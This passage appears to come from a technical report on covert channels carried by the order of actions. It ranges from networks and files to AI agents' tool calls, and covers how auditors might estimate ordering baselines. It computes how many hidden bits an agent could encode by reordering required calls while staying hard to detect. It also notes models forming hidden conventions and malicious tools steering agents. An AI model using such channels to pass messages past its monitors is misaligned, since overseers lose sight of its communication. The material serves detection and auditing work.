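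Their experiments covered partial orders of 8 to 1,024 elements. The looser accuracy setting required the estimate to be within a factor of two of the true count with probability at least 3/4, which puts a covert channel's estimated capacity within one bit. At that setting and 256 elements, their best sampling method took a few seconds on three of the four sets of partial orders drawn from real statistical models, and minutes on the fourth. An analyst with the dependency graph of a trace of several hundred actions can therefore usually get a good estimate of its capacity, though the graph is likely to be less reliable than the count.

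### Long runs with repeated action types

Drawing a separate graph for every trace becomes awkward when an agent performs thousands of actions of a few recurring types. An alternative is to specify once which types commute and apply that rule to the whole log. The computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz developed this idea to describe programs with several processes running at once.

Each action type is a letter, and a log is a string of letters. Two strings are equivalent if you can turn one into the other by swapping neighbouring letters that commute. Computer scientists call a full set of equivalent strings a Mazurkiewicz trace, although it is a set of possible logs, not the record of a single run. A less confusing name is "interchange class".

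Suppose reads (R) and searches (S) commute with each other, but writes (W) commute with neither. In the log RSSRWSR, the two reads and two searches before the write can go in six orders, and the search and read after it can go in two. The log's interchange class therefore contains 12 strings, and the choice among them can carry up to 3.6 bits to a receiver who sees only the types of the actions.

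Two action types commute only if every pair of actions of those types commutes. A write to file A commutes with a read of file B, but the types "write" and "read" don't commute if some writes and reads involve the same file. Using separate letters for each file would show more of the possible reorderings but would require a larger alphabet.

An auditor can check whether two logs are equivalent without searching through swaps. For each pair of letters that don't commute, the auditor deletes all other letters from both logs and compares what remains. Alur, Chaudhuri and colleagues show in *Compression of Partially Ordered Strings* that the logs are equivalent if and only if every comparison matches. For example, RSSRWSR becomes RRWR when only reads and writes remain, and SSWS when only searches and writes remain. Any log that gives the same two results can differ from RSSRWSR only in the order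 of reads relative to searches.

### Separating free order from the rest

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a random source's output, and the entropy rate is that average per action over a long run. The entropy rate includes all the unpredictability in an agent's log, including which actions the agent took and any order that matters because of dependencies. An analyst has to subtract everything else to find the part that comes from free order.

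Serap Savari's *Concurrent Processes and the Interchange Entropy* (2003) defines the interchange entropy as the number of bits per action needed to record a string's interchange class, which is enough to reproduce some equivalent string but not necessarily the original. Subtracting it from the ordinary entropy rate gives the information in the choice among equivalent strings.

If an agent performs a read or a search with equal probability at each step, each action adds one bit of ordinary entropy. When reads and searches don't commute, each string forms its own equivalence class, so the interchange entropy is also one bit per action and no entropy is left for free order. When they do commute, the number of reads determines the class, and recording that number takes few bits.

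| Actions | Total bits | Bits in the number of reads | Bits in free order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.71 | 7.29 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.37 | 95.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.03 | 993.97 |

The 1.97 bits for four actions match the average for Popovski and Utkovski's packets for Alice and Bob, which is the same problem. As the log grows, the number of reads contributes close to zero bits per action, so the interchange entropy is zero and the full bit per action lies in free order. If the agent performed reads 90% of the time, the ordinary entropy would be 0.47 bits per action, also all in free order in the long run.

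Most logs lie between these extremes. If an agent chooses reads, searches and writes with equal probability, the ordinary entropy is log2(3) = 1.58 bits per action. Suppose reads commute with searches, but writes commute with neither. Each write then closes off a block of reads and searches. The record must preserve how many of each the block contains, but their order within the block is free. Averaged over the possible block lengths, this free order accounts for about 0.31 bits per action. The interchange entropy is the remaining 1.28 bits.

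The difference between the entropies depends on how the agent behaves, so it is not a capacity. An agent that always alternates reads and searches has an entropy rate of zero, and the difference is also zero. But if its reads and searches commute, the agent could order them irregularly and send almost one bit per action.

With real logs, the analyst doesn't know the probabilities in advance. Savari's *On Compressing Interchange Classes of Events in a Concurrent System* shows that, for many sets of commutation rules, compression methods that don't need the probabilities approach the interchange entropy as the log grows. An analyst could therefore estimate the information in free order by compressing a log twice, once with an ordinary method and once with a method that preserves only the interchange class, and comparing the sizes.

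Alur and colleagues made a related comparison using logs of simulated communication between processes. They compressed the logs by finding repeated sequences, first with the events in a random valid order and then in an equivalent order chosen to create more repetition. For a model of mobile phones switching between base stations, choosing the order reduced the compressed description of a 100,000-event log from 55,228 symbols to 19,759. For a flow-control protocol, it fell from 27,081 to 15,456. The random orders had added a lot of detail irrelevant to what the processes did. These figures can't be converted into the capacity of an ordering channel, because they count symbols rather than bits and a better algorithm might find shorter descriptions.

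### When the agent discovers its dependencies along the way

So far the dependencies have been known from the start. But an agent often learns about later actions only from the results of earlier ones, so a graph that an analyst draws after the run can misrepresent the choices the agent had.

A dependency graph can overstate the number of possible orders. Suppose the agent knows about files A and B, and reading A reveals that it also needs C. The three reads don't affect each other, so a graph based on their effects allows six orders, or 2.58 bits. But the agent couldn't know to read C until it had read A, so only three orders were possible, or 1.58 bits.

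An analyst can also make the opposite error and count too few orders. Suppose A and B both mention C, and the agent reads A, then C, then B. The analyst sees that C's name first appeared in A and infers that C depends on A, which leaves three possible orders. But the agent could also have read B first and learned about C from that, so it had four possible orders, or two bits. No single partial order can describe this case, because C had to follow at least one of A and B but not necessarily both.

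Recording the actions open to the agent at each step avoids both errors and lets the analyst follow the agent's real choices through the run. An ordinary log of completed calls does not include these options, so the agent has to report the ones it was considering, or the analyst has to reconstruct them from what the agent knew at the time.

Even with that record, an agent that picks evenly among the open actions at each step doesn't make all complete orders equally likely. In the seven-action example, it follows a particular file-by-file order (read A, edit A, read B and so on) with probability 1/36, but a particular order with all the reads before all the edits with probability only 1/162. On average its order carries 6.3 bits, compared with 6.5 if all orders were equally likely.

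To make all 90 orders equally likely, the agent would have to weight each choice by the number of ways to finish afterwards. After reading A, it would edit A next with probability 6/30 and read B or C with probability 12/30 each. Talvitie and Koivisto use this procedure to sample uniformly once a program has counted every continuation. An agent that is still discovering its task doesn't have those counts, so log2 e(P), calculated after the run, can exceed what the agent could have achieved, even if the graph is right.

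A receiver who sees on the server that C was requested last can't tell whether the agent chose to delay that request or had only just found out about C, unless the receiver also knows what the agent had learned by then.

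## Where has order been shown to carry hidden data?

The capacities given so far are calculated, but researchers have also built working ordering channels. Most of these are on computer networks, where packets are often reordered in normal operation, with little harm.

### Why packets can arrive out of order

TCP marks each packet with a sequence number that gives its place in the stream. If packets 1, 3 and 2 arrive in that order, the receiving computer holds packet 3 until packet 2 arrives, then passes the data to the application in the right order, so the application can't tell that the packets were out of order. But a program that watches the packets before TCP sorts them can see the order in which they arrived, and a sender can use that order to encode a message.

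Networks also reorder packets by accident. El-Atawy, Duan and Al-Shaer gave two causes in *A Novel Class of Robust Covert Channels Using Out-of-Order Packets* (2017): devices handle several packets in parallel, so a later packet can finish first, and packets from the same connection can take different routes. They considered the first cause more important and expected it to persist as routers did more work in parallel.

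Accidental packet reordering makes a hidden message harder to detect, because a few misplaced packets are normal, but it also damages the message. If a sender swaps two packets to signal a one and the network swaps them back, the receiver reads a zero.

The amount of reordering is hard to describe with a single number. Packet 4 arrives too early in both 4, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, 3, but it passes three packets in the first order and only one in the second. El-Atawy and colleagues therefore measure reordering as a distribution, which gives the share of packets that arrive in place, one place away, two places away and so on.

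### From a proposal to working tools

The Information Hiding Patterns Project cites a 2002 paper by Ahsan and Kundur as an example of message ordering. Luo, Chan and Chang, in *Cloak* (2007), describe Ahsan and Kundur's method as rearranging the packets of IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypting internet traffic. IPsec encrypts the packets' contents but leaves their sequence numbers readable, so encryption alone doesn't close an ordering channel. El-Atawy and colleagues later criticized the method for using a fixed number of patterns and lacking a general analysis.

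Cloak encodes the message in how it distributes packets over several TCP connections. Because the sender chooses which connection to use for each packet, this isn't a pure ordering channel.

*Superimposing permutational covert channels onto reliable stream protocols* (Levy, Paduch and Khan, 2008) presents PERMEATE, an open-source toolkit that hides data in the order of packets. It rearranges packets after TCP has numbered them and reads their order at the other end before TCP restores it. The ordinary data therefore arrives intact, and neither the sending nor the receiving application has to change.

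El-Atawy and Al-Shaer (2009) next dealt with the network's own reordering. In *Building covert channels over the packet reordering phenomenon*, they chose permutations to make the channel more reliable and matched their frequencies to those in real traffic. They also built a simple tool and calculated the channel's bandwidth. The 2017 paper, written with Duan, gives fuller results.

A 700 MB file fills about 466,000 packets. If the sender could put them in any order, the order could carry about 8.1 million hidden bits, but no TCP software could cope with so much reordering. If the packets are grouped into fixed pairs and the sender can only swap the two within a pair, the capacity is 233,000 bits, and on average half the pairs are out of order. If only 5% of the pairs are swapped, the capacity falls to about 67,000 bits, or roughly 8 kilobytes.

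Protecting the message against accidental reordering reduces the capacity further. Three packets have six possible orders, which can carry 2.58 bits. If the sender uses only 123, 231 and 312, any single swap of neighbours produces one of the three unused orders, so the receiver can detect the error, but the capacity falls to 1.58 bits. If the sender uses only 123 and 321, the receiver can also correct the swap, but the packets carry only one bit.

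El-Atawy and colleagues tested the effect on a recorded sequence of packets that they chose because it was heavily reordered, with about 14% of packets out of place. When they divided the sequence into groups of four packets, 87.3% of the groups had no errors and 95.4% had at most one. They also calculated error rates for a sender that encodes one bit per group by using only two orders.

| Packets per group | Hidden bits per packet | Groups with an unnoticed error | Groups with an uncorrected error |
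|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.12% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.0035% | 0.79% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.0007% | 0.015% |

Two packets have only two possible orders, and the sender uses both, so the receiver cannot detect an error. Longer groups are much more reliable but carry fewer bits per packet.

The team also ran the channel between ten computers on six continents using PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. Every pair of computers exchanged 1,500-byte packets at 100 per second. Longer routes displaced longer runs of packets, and shifts of more than ten packets occurred only on connections that involved Africa or Australia. The receiver could still read a group if all its packets shifted together, because their order within the group stayed the same.

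The tool sent specially made packets to a dummy application, so the experiment didn't test the channel inside a real file transfer. The paper's capacities are also calculated, not measured. In one example, the network naturally reverses 10% of packet pairs, and the sender adds enough redundancy to correct one error in every four bits. The channel needs about 30 packets for each hidden bit. At PlanetLab's 100 packets per second, this would be 3.3 bits per second, so sending a 128-bit encryption key would take about 38 seconds.

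El-Atawy and colleagues acknowledge that their channel suits only small amounts of data, such as a short command or a file's fingerprint. They submitted the paper in 2013 and last revised it in early 2015, so the results are older than the publication date suggests.

### ProtoLeaks and the order of requests

In *ProtoLeaks*, Swinnen, Strackx and colleagues hid data in the order of whole requests to different servers. They started from the observation that neither people nor background programs always do things in the same order. This makes ProtoLeaks the closest precedent for an ordering channel in an agent's tool calls.

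Its basic unit is a "network object", a combination of a protocol and a server. For example, object A could be loading a page from a news site, object B checking for mail on a mail server, and object C logging in to a file server. The receiver has to see all three requests, either by watching a link they all pass through or by controlling all three servers.

The sender waits for the server to acknowledge each request before it sends the next, so the network can't change their order. An agent has the same advantage if it waits for the result of each tool call before making another, but not if it makes its calls in parallel.

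ProtoLeaks has two versions. In the first, the sender uses every object exactly once per message, so three objects give 3! = 6 sequences, or 2.58 bits. In the second, the sender can repeat objects, so three requests can form 3^3 = 27 sequences (including AAA and ABA), or 4.75 bits.

In the version with repeats, both the choice of servers and the order of requests carry data. If the sender uses all 27 sequences equally often, the number of requests to each server carries 3.12 bits on average, and the order carries the other 1.63. So allowing repeats increases the total but reduces the part that comes from order.

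Swinnen and colleagues measured how fast they could send requests and get acknowledgements. They averaged about 60 per second when each request was a single packet and 35 per second when it was a complete session, such as a login. Multiplying these rates by the number of bits per request gives the capacity. With 100 objects and messages of 100 requests, the results are:

| Version | Bits per request | At 60 packets per second | At 35 sessions per second |
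|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats allowed | 6.64 | 399 bits per second | 233 bits per second |
| Each object once | 5.25 | 315 bits per second | 184 bits per second |

The paper reports 399 bits per second, but order accounts for only about 290 of those. The channel is still far faster than the 3.3 bits per second calculated for packet reordering, partly because it doesn't have to protect the message from network errors. An agent that makes one tool call every few seconds would send far fewer bits per second, but the same number per call.

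In another test, the team used the version without repeats and made its traffic resemble one day of a workstation's ordinary traffic from a 2012 dataset. When the hidden channel added about 10% to the day's traffic, it sent 20,969 bits in 3,584 packets, or about 5.9 bits per packet. Two statistical tests did not distinguish the generated traffic from the ordinary traffic. But both tests used only the packets' send times, not the order of their destinations, so they show little about whether a monitor could detect the ordering channel.

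Decoding was also easy because the receiver worked from a saved log of everything the sender had sent. Collecting the order from 100 separate servers would be harder. Swinnen and colleagues give no error rate.

The requests in ProtoLeaks serve only to carry the message, so a defender could find the channel by looking for unnecessary requests. An agent can instead send a message by reordering calls that its task requires, which leaves no unnecessary requests to find.

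### Directories, palettes, attributes and rows

The order of stored items can carry a message too, and the receiver can read it long after the sender has finished. The capacity again depends on the number of distinct items.

| Stored list | Example size | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes in an HTML tag | 5 attributes | 6.9 bits |
| Files in a FAT directory | 100 files | 525 bits |
| Colours in an image palette | 256 colours | 1,684 bits |
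| Rows in a database table | 1,000 rows | 8,529 bits |

These figures are log2(n!) for each list, so they are upper bounds rather than measurements.

FAT, an old file system that many memory cards still use, stores each directory as a list of entries. The computer finds a file by searching the list for its name, so the entries can be in any order. File managers usually sort the names before showing them, so a person browsing the card may not see the stored order, but a program that reads the directory directly can. Copying the files to another card creates a new list, in whatever order the copying program writes them.

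A GIF image has a palette of up to 256 colours, and each pixel gives the number of its colour in that palette. If a program rearranges the palette and renumbers the pixels to match, the picture looks the same. The order of a full palette can hold a hidden message of 210 eight-bit characters, regardless of the picture's size. Software that saves the image again may build a new palette and destroy the message.

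HTML tags hold less because each has only a few attributes, such as a link's address and title. Browsers treat attributes as an unordered set. A page with 200 tags of five attributes each could carry about 1,380 bits. But many tools that generate web pages write attributes in a consistent order, which would make unusual variation easier to notice.

Network messages contain similar lists. A 2012 paper by Rios, Onieva and Lopez describes hiding data in DHCP, the protocol a computer uses to ask for a network address. The Information Hiding Patterns Project cites the paper as evidence for its category of channels that rearrange the elements of a message. The same count applies to the order of keys in an agent's messages.

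A table in a relational database has no defined row order, and a query that doesn't specify one can return the rows in any order. The sender can therefore arrange the rows in many ways to encode a message, but the receiver may not see that arrangement. An exported copy of the table has its rows in a fixed order, whereas a query may return them in a different order each time.

### Useful messages in the order

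The owner of a database can use row order to detect tampering. For example, a program can use the contents of ten rows and a secret key to calculate one of their 3,628,800 possible orders, then store the rows in that order as a watermark. If someone later changes a value, the program can detect the change by recalculating the order and comparing it with the stored one. The chance that the two still match by accident is about 1 in 3.6 million.

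The calculation has to give the same answer whatever order the rows are in, or the program couldn't check them after arranging them. This watermark doesn't alter any of the data, but sorting the table also breaks the match, so the owner can't tell a harmless rearrangement from a changed value without looking further.

Protocol coding uses order to send extra data through an existing communication system. *Protocol Coding through Reordering of User Resources* (Popovski and Utkovski, 2010) gives an example in which Alice sends Bob 16 packets of 50 bits each. Four bits of each packet hold a label from 0 to 15, which leaves 736 bits for data. Alice can send another log2(16!) ≈ 44.25 bits by choosing the order of the packets, for a total of 780.25 bits.

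If Alice and Bob could redesign the system for a fast link that never loses packets, one bit of label per packet would be enough and they could send 784 bits. So the order recovers almost all of the capacity that the longer labels waste, without changing Bob's old equipment. Popovski and Utkovski suggest this as a test of efficiency, because a protocol with room for extra bits in its ordering is not making the best use of its link.

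A mobile base station can similarly send extra data through its choice of which radio channel to assign each user. With eight users and eight equivalent channels, it can choose from 8! assignments, so each assignment carries 15.3 extra bits. It can send the most when every channel goes to a different user, which is also when the network is busiest and extra capacity is most useful.

The extra rate is low, but the bits are unusually reliable. A receiver reads them from the packet headers, which mobile systems protect against errors more heavily than the data. A device too far away to receive the data could therefore still get a slow message. Popovski and Utkovski propose several uses for this:

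- waking up sensors that spend most of their time asleep to save power
- telling nearby devices which radio frequencies are free
- adding control messages that the original standard didn't provide for.

These are proposals backed by calculations, and they depend on the base station being able to delay packets slightly. If Alice has to resend a corrupted packet, it arrives later than she intended and damages the extra message. Rules for sharing the network fairly may also prevent her from using some of the orders.

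### What a working channel needs

All of these channels work only if the sender can choose the order, the receiver can see it, and nothing changes it in transit.

| Case | Why the order is free | Who can see it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP packets | TCP restores the order | Anyone who sees the packets before TCP sorts them | Routers, parallel routes and lost packets |
| ProtoLeaks | The requests don't depend on each other | Someone who watches a shared link or controls all the servers | Very little, because the sender waits for each acknowledgement |
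| Protocol coding | Users can tolerate a short delay | Any device that can read the packet headers | Repeated packets |
| FAT directory | The computer finds files by name | A program that reads the stored directory | Copying files to a new directory |
| Image palette | A program can renumber the pixels | Anyone with the image file | Saving the image again |
| HTML attributes | Browsers ignore the order | Anyone with the page's source | Software that rewrites the page |
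| Database rows | The database promises no order | Someone with the stored table or an export | Sorting or reloading the table |

The conditions can be met to different degrees. TCP tolerates some reordering but slows down if there is too much, so packets only partly meet the first condition. ProtoLeaks meets it more fully, but its receiver has to collect requests that went to different places, which makes the second condition harder to meet.

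A message may survive a partial failure of the third condition. El-Atawy and colleagues deliberately delayed 5% of packets on a route between Los Angeles and Princeton. When the sender used all 24 orders of four packets, the disruption damaged 13% to 14% of the groups. When the sender used only two of the orders and corrected errors, the damage fell to between 0.01% and 3.7%, depending on how far the packets moved. Each group then carried one bit instead of 4.58.

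The network experiments date from the 2000s and early 2010s, and none involved a language model. Their speeds and error rates depended on the networks and software of that time, so those measurements don't apply to agents. The capacity formulas still apply because the number of possible orders doesn't depend on the technology.

An agent's trace can easily meet the second and third conditions. A log that lists sequential tool calls as they happen shows their order to anyone who can read it, and usually keeps that order when someone copies the file. The agent's freedom to choose the order is less certain, because ProtoLeaks chose independent requests, while an agent has to make the calls its task requires.

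## How free are AI agents to choose the order of what they do?

An agent combines a language model with surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness. The model writes each request for an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. Either can determine the order of actions. If the model requests file B, receives its contents and then requests file A, the model has chosen the order. The model has no influence over the order if the scaffold always searches, then edits, then runs the tests.

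| Where order arises | What sets it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Successive tool calls | The model, within the scaffold's rules | Anyone with the trace, or a server that gets all the calls |
| Several calls in one turn | The model sets the written order, the scaffold the order of execution | Readers of the trace see the written order, servers see the order of arrival |
| File edits | Usually the model | Anyone with the trace |
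| Commits | The model, unless a person or the scaffold makes them | Anyone with the project's history |
| Items in a written list | The model, unless the task asks for a particular order | Anyone who reads the text |
| Keys in structured output | The model, or the scaffold if it enforces an order | The receiving program and anyone with the raw output |
| Messages to other agents | The model, or the scaffold if agents take turns | The system's operator, and other agents if they share a log |

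The order of an agent's commits can last longer than the order of its edits. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project in a version-control system such as Git. If an agent edits five files and saves them in one commit, the snapshot lists the files by name, so only the trace shows which one the agent edited first. If it saves five independent edits as five commits, the project's history records which of the 120 possible orders it used, or 6.9 bits, and everyone who copies the full history gets that order. Combining the commits into one removes the order from the history.

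The order of messages is harder for a receiver to use. An agent can send one message to each of three other agents in six different orders, but each recipient gets only one of the messages. Without a shared log or reliable timestamps, a recipient can't tell whether its message was sent first or last.

### Several calls in one turn

Many current agents request several tool calls at once. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that Claude may by default request several tools in a single response. The interface doesn't prescribe an execution order, so the developer's code can run the calls at the same time, one after another as written, or in some mixture. Each result carries the identifier of its call so that the model can match them up. An earlier version of the documentation called such calls "unordered". LangChain's *How to disable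 parallel tool calling*, an older guide for an agent framework, describes parallel calls as the default for OpenAI's models too.

Anthropic's tools for operating a computer and a browser are stricter. When Claude requests several actions in one turn, the developer's code must run them in the order written and stop at the first failure. Order matters here because one action can depend on another, such as clicking on a form before typing into it.

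For other tools, the written order and the execution order can differ. Suppose the model requests B, A and C in one turn and the scaffold starts all three reads at once. The log still shows B, A, C, but the server receives the requests in an order that depends on the scaffold and the network. Parallel calls can therefore close the channel to the server's operator while leaving it fully open to anyone with the log.

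They also let the agent choose how to group its calls. A sequence of three reads can be split into turns in four ways (all together, two then one, one then two, or three separate turns). Combined with the six orders, this makes 24 possible traces, or 4.58 bits instead of 2.58. An observer who sees which calls shared a turn, but not their written order within it, can distinguish 13 cases, or 3.70 bits. Developers can limit Claude to one call per response, which removes the choice of grouping but leaves the six orders.

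How an agent groups its tool calls also depends on its instructions. Anthropic suggests a prompt that tells the model to read three files with three simultaneous calls. Because a model may still make its calls one at a time on some prompts, Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) offers a wrapper tool for the same purpose. An auditor who compares traces from before and after a change to the prompt or tools could mistake the new grouping for a signal.

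### How much do runs of the same task differ?

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 short office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any variation came from the models. Over ten runs of a task, the models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tools. When two runs differed, they diverged within the first two steps 60% of the time. Vaguely worded tasks produced more sequences (2.4 on average) than scheduling tasks (1.6).

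If ten runs produce k different sequences, the variation among them is at most log2(k) bits. Yagubyan's averages therefore imply at most about 0.7 bits per task for the most consistent models and 1.7 bits for the least consistent.

Those figures can overstate or understate how much the order varies. They can overstate it because the sequences may also differ in which tools the model used or how often it used them. They can understate it because the sequences contain only tool names, so they don't show when an agent reads the same files in a different order. Yagubyan also compared the arguments of the calls step by step, and they matched less well than the tool names (0.69 against 0.87 on two scales from 0 to 1). Swapping two file reads would lower the argument score, but so would rewording a search.

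In a simulated household used in *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the command "go to" made up 41% to 60% of the agents' steps. A log of commands without destinations would leave out most of what the agents decided at those steps.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found somewhat more variation in agents that answered questions by searching and retrieving documents. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different action sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. In a smaller test of 20 questions, with five runs of each, Mehta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

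| Model | Sequences at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Gemini initially repeated the same action sequence in more than 99% of runs, even at temperature 0.7. After Mehta changed a second sampling setting, it averaged 3.2 different sequences in the main experiment. An auditor who tested only the original settings would have concluded that the model almost never varied its actions.

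Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the trace. For one model, the median point of divergence was the fifth token (a word or piece of a word) at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. The differences at temperature 0 come from causes such as rounding errors and how a server processes several requests together.

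In two runs at temperature 0, the model produced the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and failed the task, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Small numerical differences had changed what the agent did, even though no message was being sent.

### Different agents have different habits

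An ordering habit is the probability distribution over orders that an agent shows when it is not signalling. Both the model and the scaffold shape it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents and measured the entropy of the procedures (recurring groups of actions) they used. Claude 3.5 had an entropy of 5.56 bits in a scaffold that let it choose its next step, but 0.00 bits in Agentless, a scaffold with a fixed pipeline. These figures describe the mix of procedures, not their order, but they show that a scaffold can completely remove a model's freedom to choose.

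Oderinwale also counted which action followed which. For Claude 4, 60.3% of all transitions went from one file read to another. Consecutive reads often commute, so an agent is likely to have the most freedom of order in long runs of them. Some of that freedom is only apparent, because something in one file may have led the agent to read the next.

Newer models have recognizable habits too. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 traces from 125 configurations, each a combination of model, scaffold and settings. They described each configuration with eight numbers. Four were the shares of different kinds of action, and the others measured features such as how often the agent switched between kinds and whether it inspected its changes after the last edit. From these numbers alone, they identified the right configuration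 among 111 in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% by chance.

The four shares alone gave 62.6%, so the way the agents moved between actions and checked their work added a lot. But some configurations had worked on different tasks, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

Badertdinov and Golubev checked whether the differences were noise by splitting runs of the same configuration into halves and comparing the halves on six measures of behaviour. The halves differed on three or more measures in 0.78% of splits, compared with 96.7% of pairs of different models that had nearly equal success rates and ran in the same scaffold.

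A model's habits can change with its settings. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after the final edit in 12.7% of runs at low reasoning effort, compared with 66.8% at the highest effort. An auditor therefore needs a separate baseline for each configuration. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) similarly notes that a short trace may reflect an efficient search or just a low step limit.

These studies classify actions by type, so they don't show how often agents read files alphabetically, or how models order the items in a list or the keys in a record. They also don't show how evenly a model would spread its choices if asked to put ten names in random order. Many of these orders are probably predictable. For example, a directory listing is often alphabetical, so an agent that works down the list will read the files alphabetically even if no rule requires it.

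### Why a habit matters

An agent with a strong ordering habit varies its order little, even when all the files are independent. Suppose an agent reads ten files alphabetically in 95% of runs and chooses evenly among the other orders in the rest. The entropy of its order is then about 1.4 bits. It would be about 11.9 bits if the agent read alphabetically in half of runs, and 0.3 bits if it did so in 99%.

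An agent with this habit could still use all 3,628,800 orders to signal, so the channel's capacity is still 21.8 bits per trace, but its traces would then look very different from its usual ones. To keep exactly the same distribution of orders, it could send at most 1.4 bits per trace on average.

The entropy also depends on what the auditor knows. For example, an agent might always start with the file named in an error message and read the rest alphabetically. Its order changes from task to task, so an auditor who sees only the file names would measure considerable entropy. If the auditor could also see the error messages, every order would be predictable and the entropy would be zero.

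### Estimating the entropy from repeated runs

The simplest method is to run the same task many times under the same settings and count how often each order appears. If an order appears in a fraction p of the runs, it contributes −p log2(p) bits. Suppose ten runs of the three-file task give these results:

| Order | Runs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 7 | 0.36 bits |
| ACB | 2 | 0.46 bits |
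| BAC | 1 | 0.33 bits |
| Total | 10 | 1.16 bits |

This estimate is too low on average because it leaves out orders that the agent sometimes uses but that didn't appear in the sample. The sample also makes the observed orders look more unevenly distributed than they are. With N runs, the estimate can't exceed log2(N) bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten runs, however unpredictable the agent is.

The table shows what happens when an agent really does use every order equally often.

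| Files | True entropy | Average estimate from 10 runs | Average estimate from 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.58 bits | 2.16 bits | 2.55 bits |
| 4 | 4.58 bits | 2.97 bits | 4.41 bits |
| 10 | 21.79 bits | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits |

A common adjustment, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (k − 1)/(1.386N) bits to the estimate, where k is the number of different orders observed. This raises the estimate in the three-file example from 1.16 to 1.30 bits. The correction helps much less when most possible orders never appear. For the agent with ten files, ten runs would almost certainly give ten different orders, and the correction would raise the estimate from 3.3 bits to only 4.0.

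Ma and colleagues use a measure that is less affected by small samples. They compare every pair of runs that reached the same situation and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent chose the same action. If the runs are independent, this share is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two runs have the same action at that point. The −log2 of the true probability is the Rényi entropy of order two, which is never larger than the ordinary entropy.

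In the three-file example, 22 of the 45 pairs have the same order, which gives about 1.03 bits. The logarithm introduces a small bias, and if no two runs agree, the method can't give a finite estimate. That result would still suggest that the agent regularly uses many orders.

Comparing runs when they reach the same situation also shows where they differ. In one household task, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of its ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agreed on the first action. Later, all ten runs reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there. A position-by-position comparison would have missed some of this agreement, because the runs reached that countertop at different steps.

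For a long list, an auditor can estimate the entropy of each Lehmer digit and add the results, which takes far fewer runs than estimating the entropy of the whole order directly. The sum of the digits' true entropies can't be lower than the true entropy of the whole order, but it can be higher if the digits depend on each other. Pooling runs of different tasks gives the auditor more data but can also overstate the entropy, because an agent that follows a different fixed order for each task will appear to vary its order.

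Even the share of runs that follow the most common order is hard to estimate precisely. Mehta gives a general bound, at 95% confidence, on how far an observed share of runs may be from the true share. The margin is 43 percentage points for ten runs and 30 points for 20 runs. By the same formula, a margin of five points requires 738 runs. The bound is conservative, so actual errors will often be smaller, but ten runs are too few to establish a precise baseline.

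### Do agents use ordering channels?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent deliberately signalling through the order of its actions. This absence is weak evidence that it never happens, because most reordering is invisible in logs that record only types of action. The closest demonstration is the order test by Liang and colleagues, but the agent in that test was following cues on a web page and had no message of its own to send.

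A similar risk comes from planted instructions. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues studied malicious tools that an agent's developer might install alongside useful ones. Agents use tools' descriptions to decide which to call and when. If a malicious tool's description says that it prepares the input for a popular search tool, for example, the agent calls it just before the search. Li and colleagues tested 66 real tools from two agent frameworks and could insert a malicious tool next to at least 75% of them. They used its position to collect or alter data, not to encode a message in the order, but the experiment shows that an outsider can influence the order of an agent's actions without changing the model.

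An agent could also use the order of its actions to pursue its own aims. The closest evidence is about wording rather than order. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Despite Instructions* that some recent models formed hidden conventions in ordinary messages during experiments.

The most likely explanation for an unusual order is harmless variation. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that agents can produce the same correct change to a program through different inspection, editing and testing steps. Results can also vary widely. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored between 0 and 0.679 in three runs from the same starting state.

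Some deliberate patterns are harmless too. *TrajMark* (2026) hides an ownership mark in a coding agent's choice between interchangeable ways of reading a file, so the owner can later show where a trace came from. A monitor that wasn't set up to recognize the mark would find a real hidden signal and could easily misjudge its purpose.

The order C, A, B could come from any of these causes. An auditor who suspects a planted instruction can run the task repeatedly with and without the suspect text and see whether the distribution of orders changes. An aim of the agent's own is harder to test for, because the auditor can't remove it and run the task again.

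## How can a signal in the order be told from an agent's ordinary habits?

Suppose an agent usually reads file A before file B, but today it read B first. The reversal could encode a hidden bit, or it could be ordinary variation. An auditor can't tell which from one trace, but one who knows how often the agent ordinarily reads B first can calculate how unlikely a series of such reversals would be.

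### Two hypotheses and two errors

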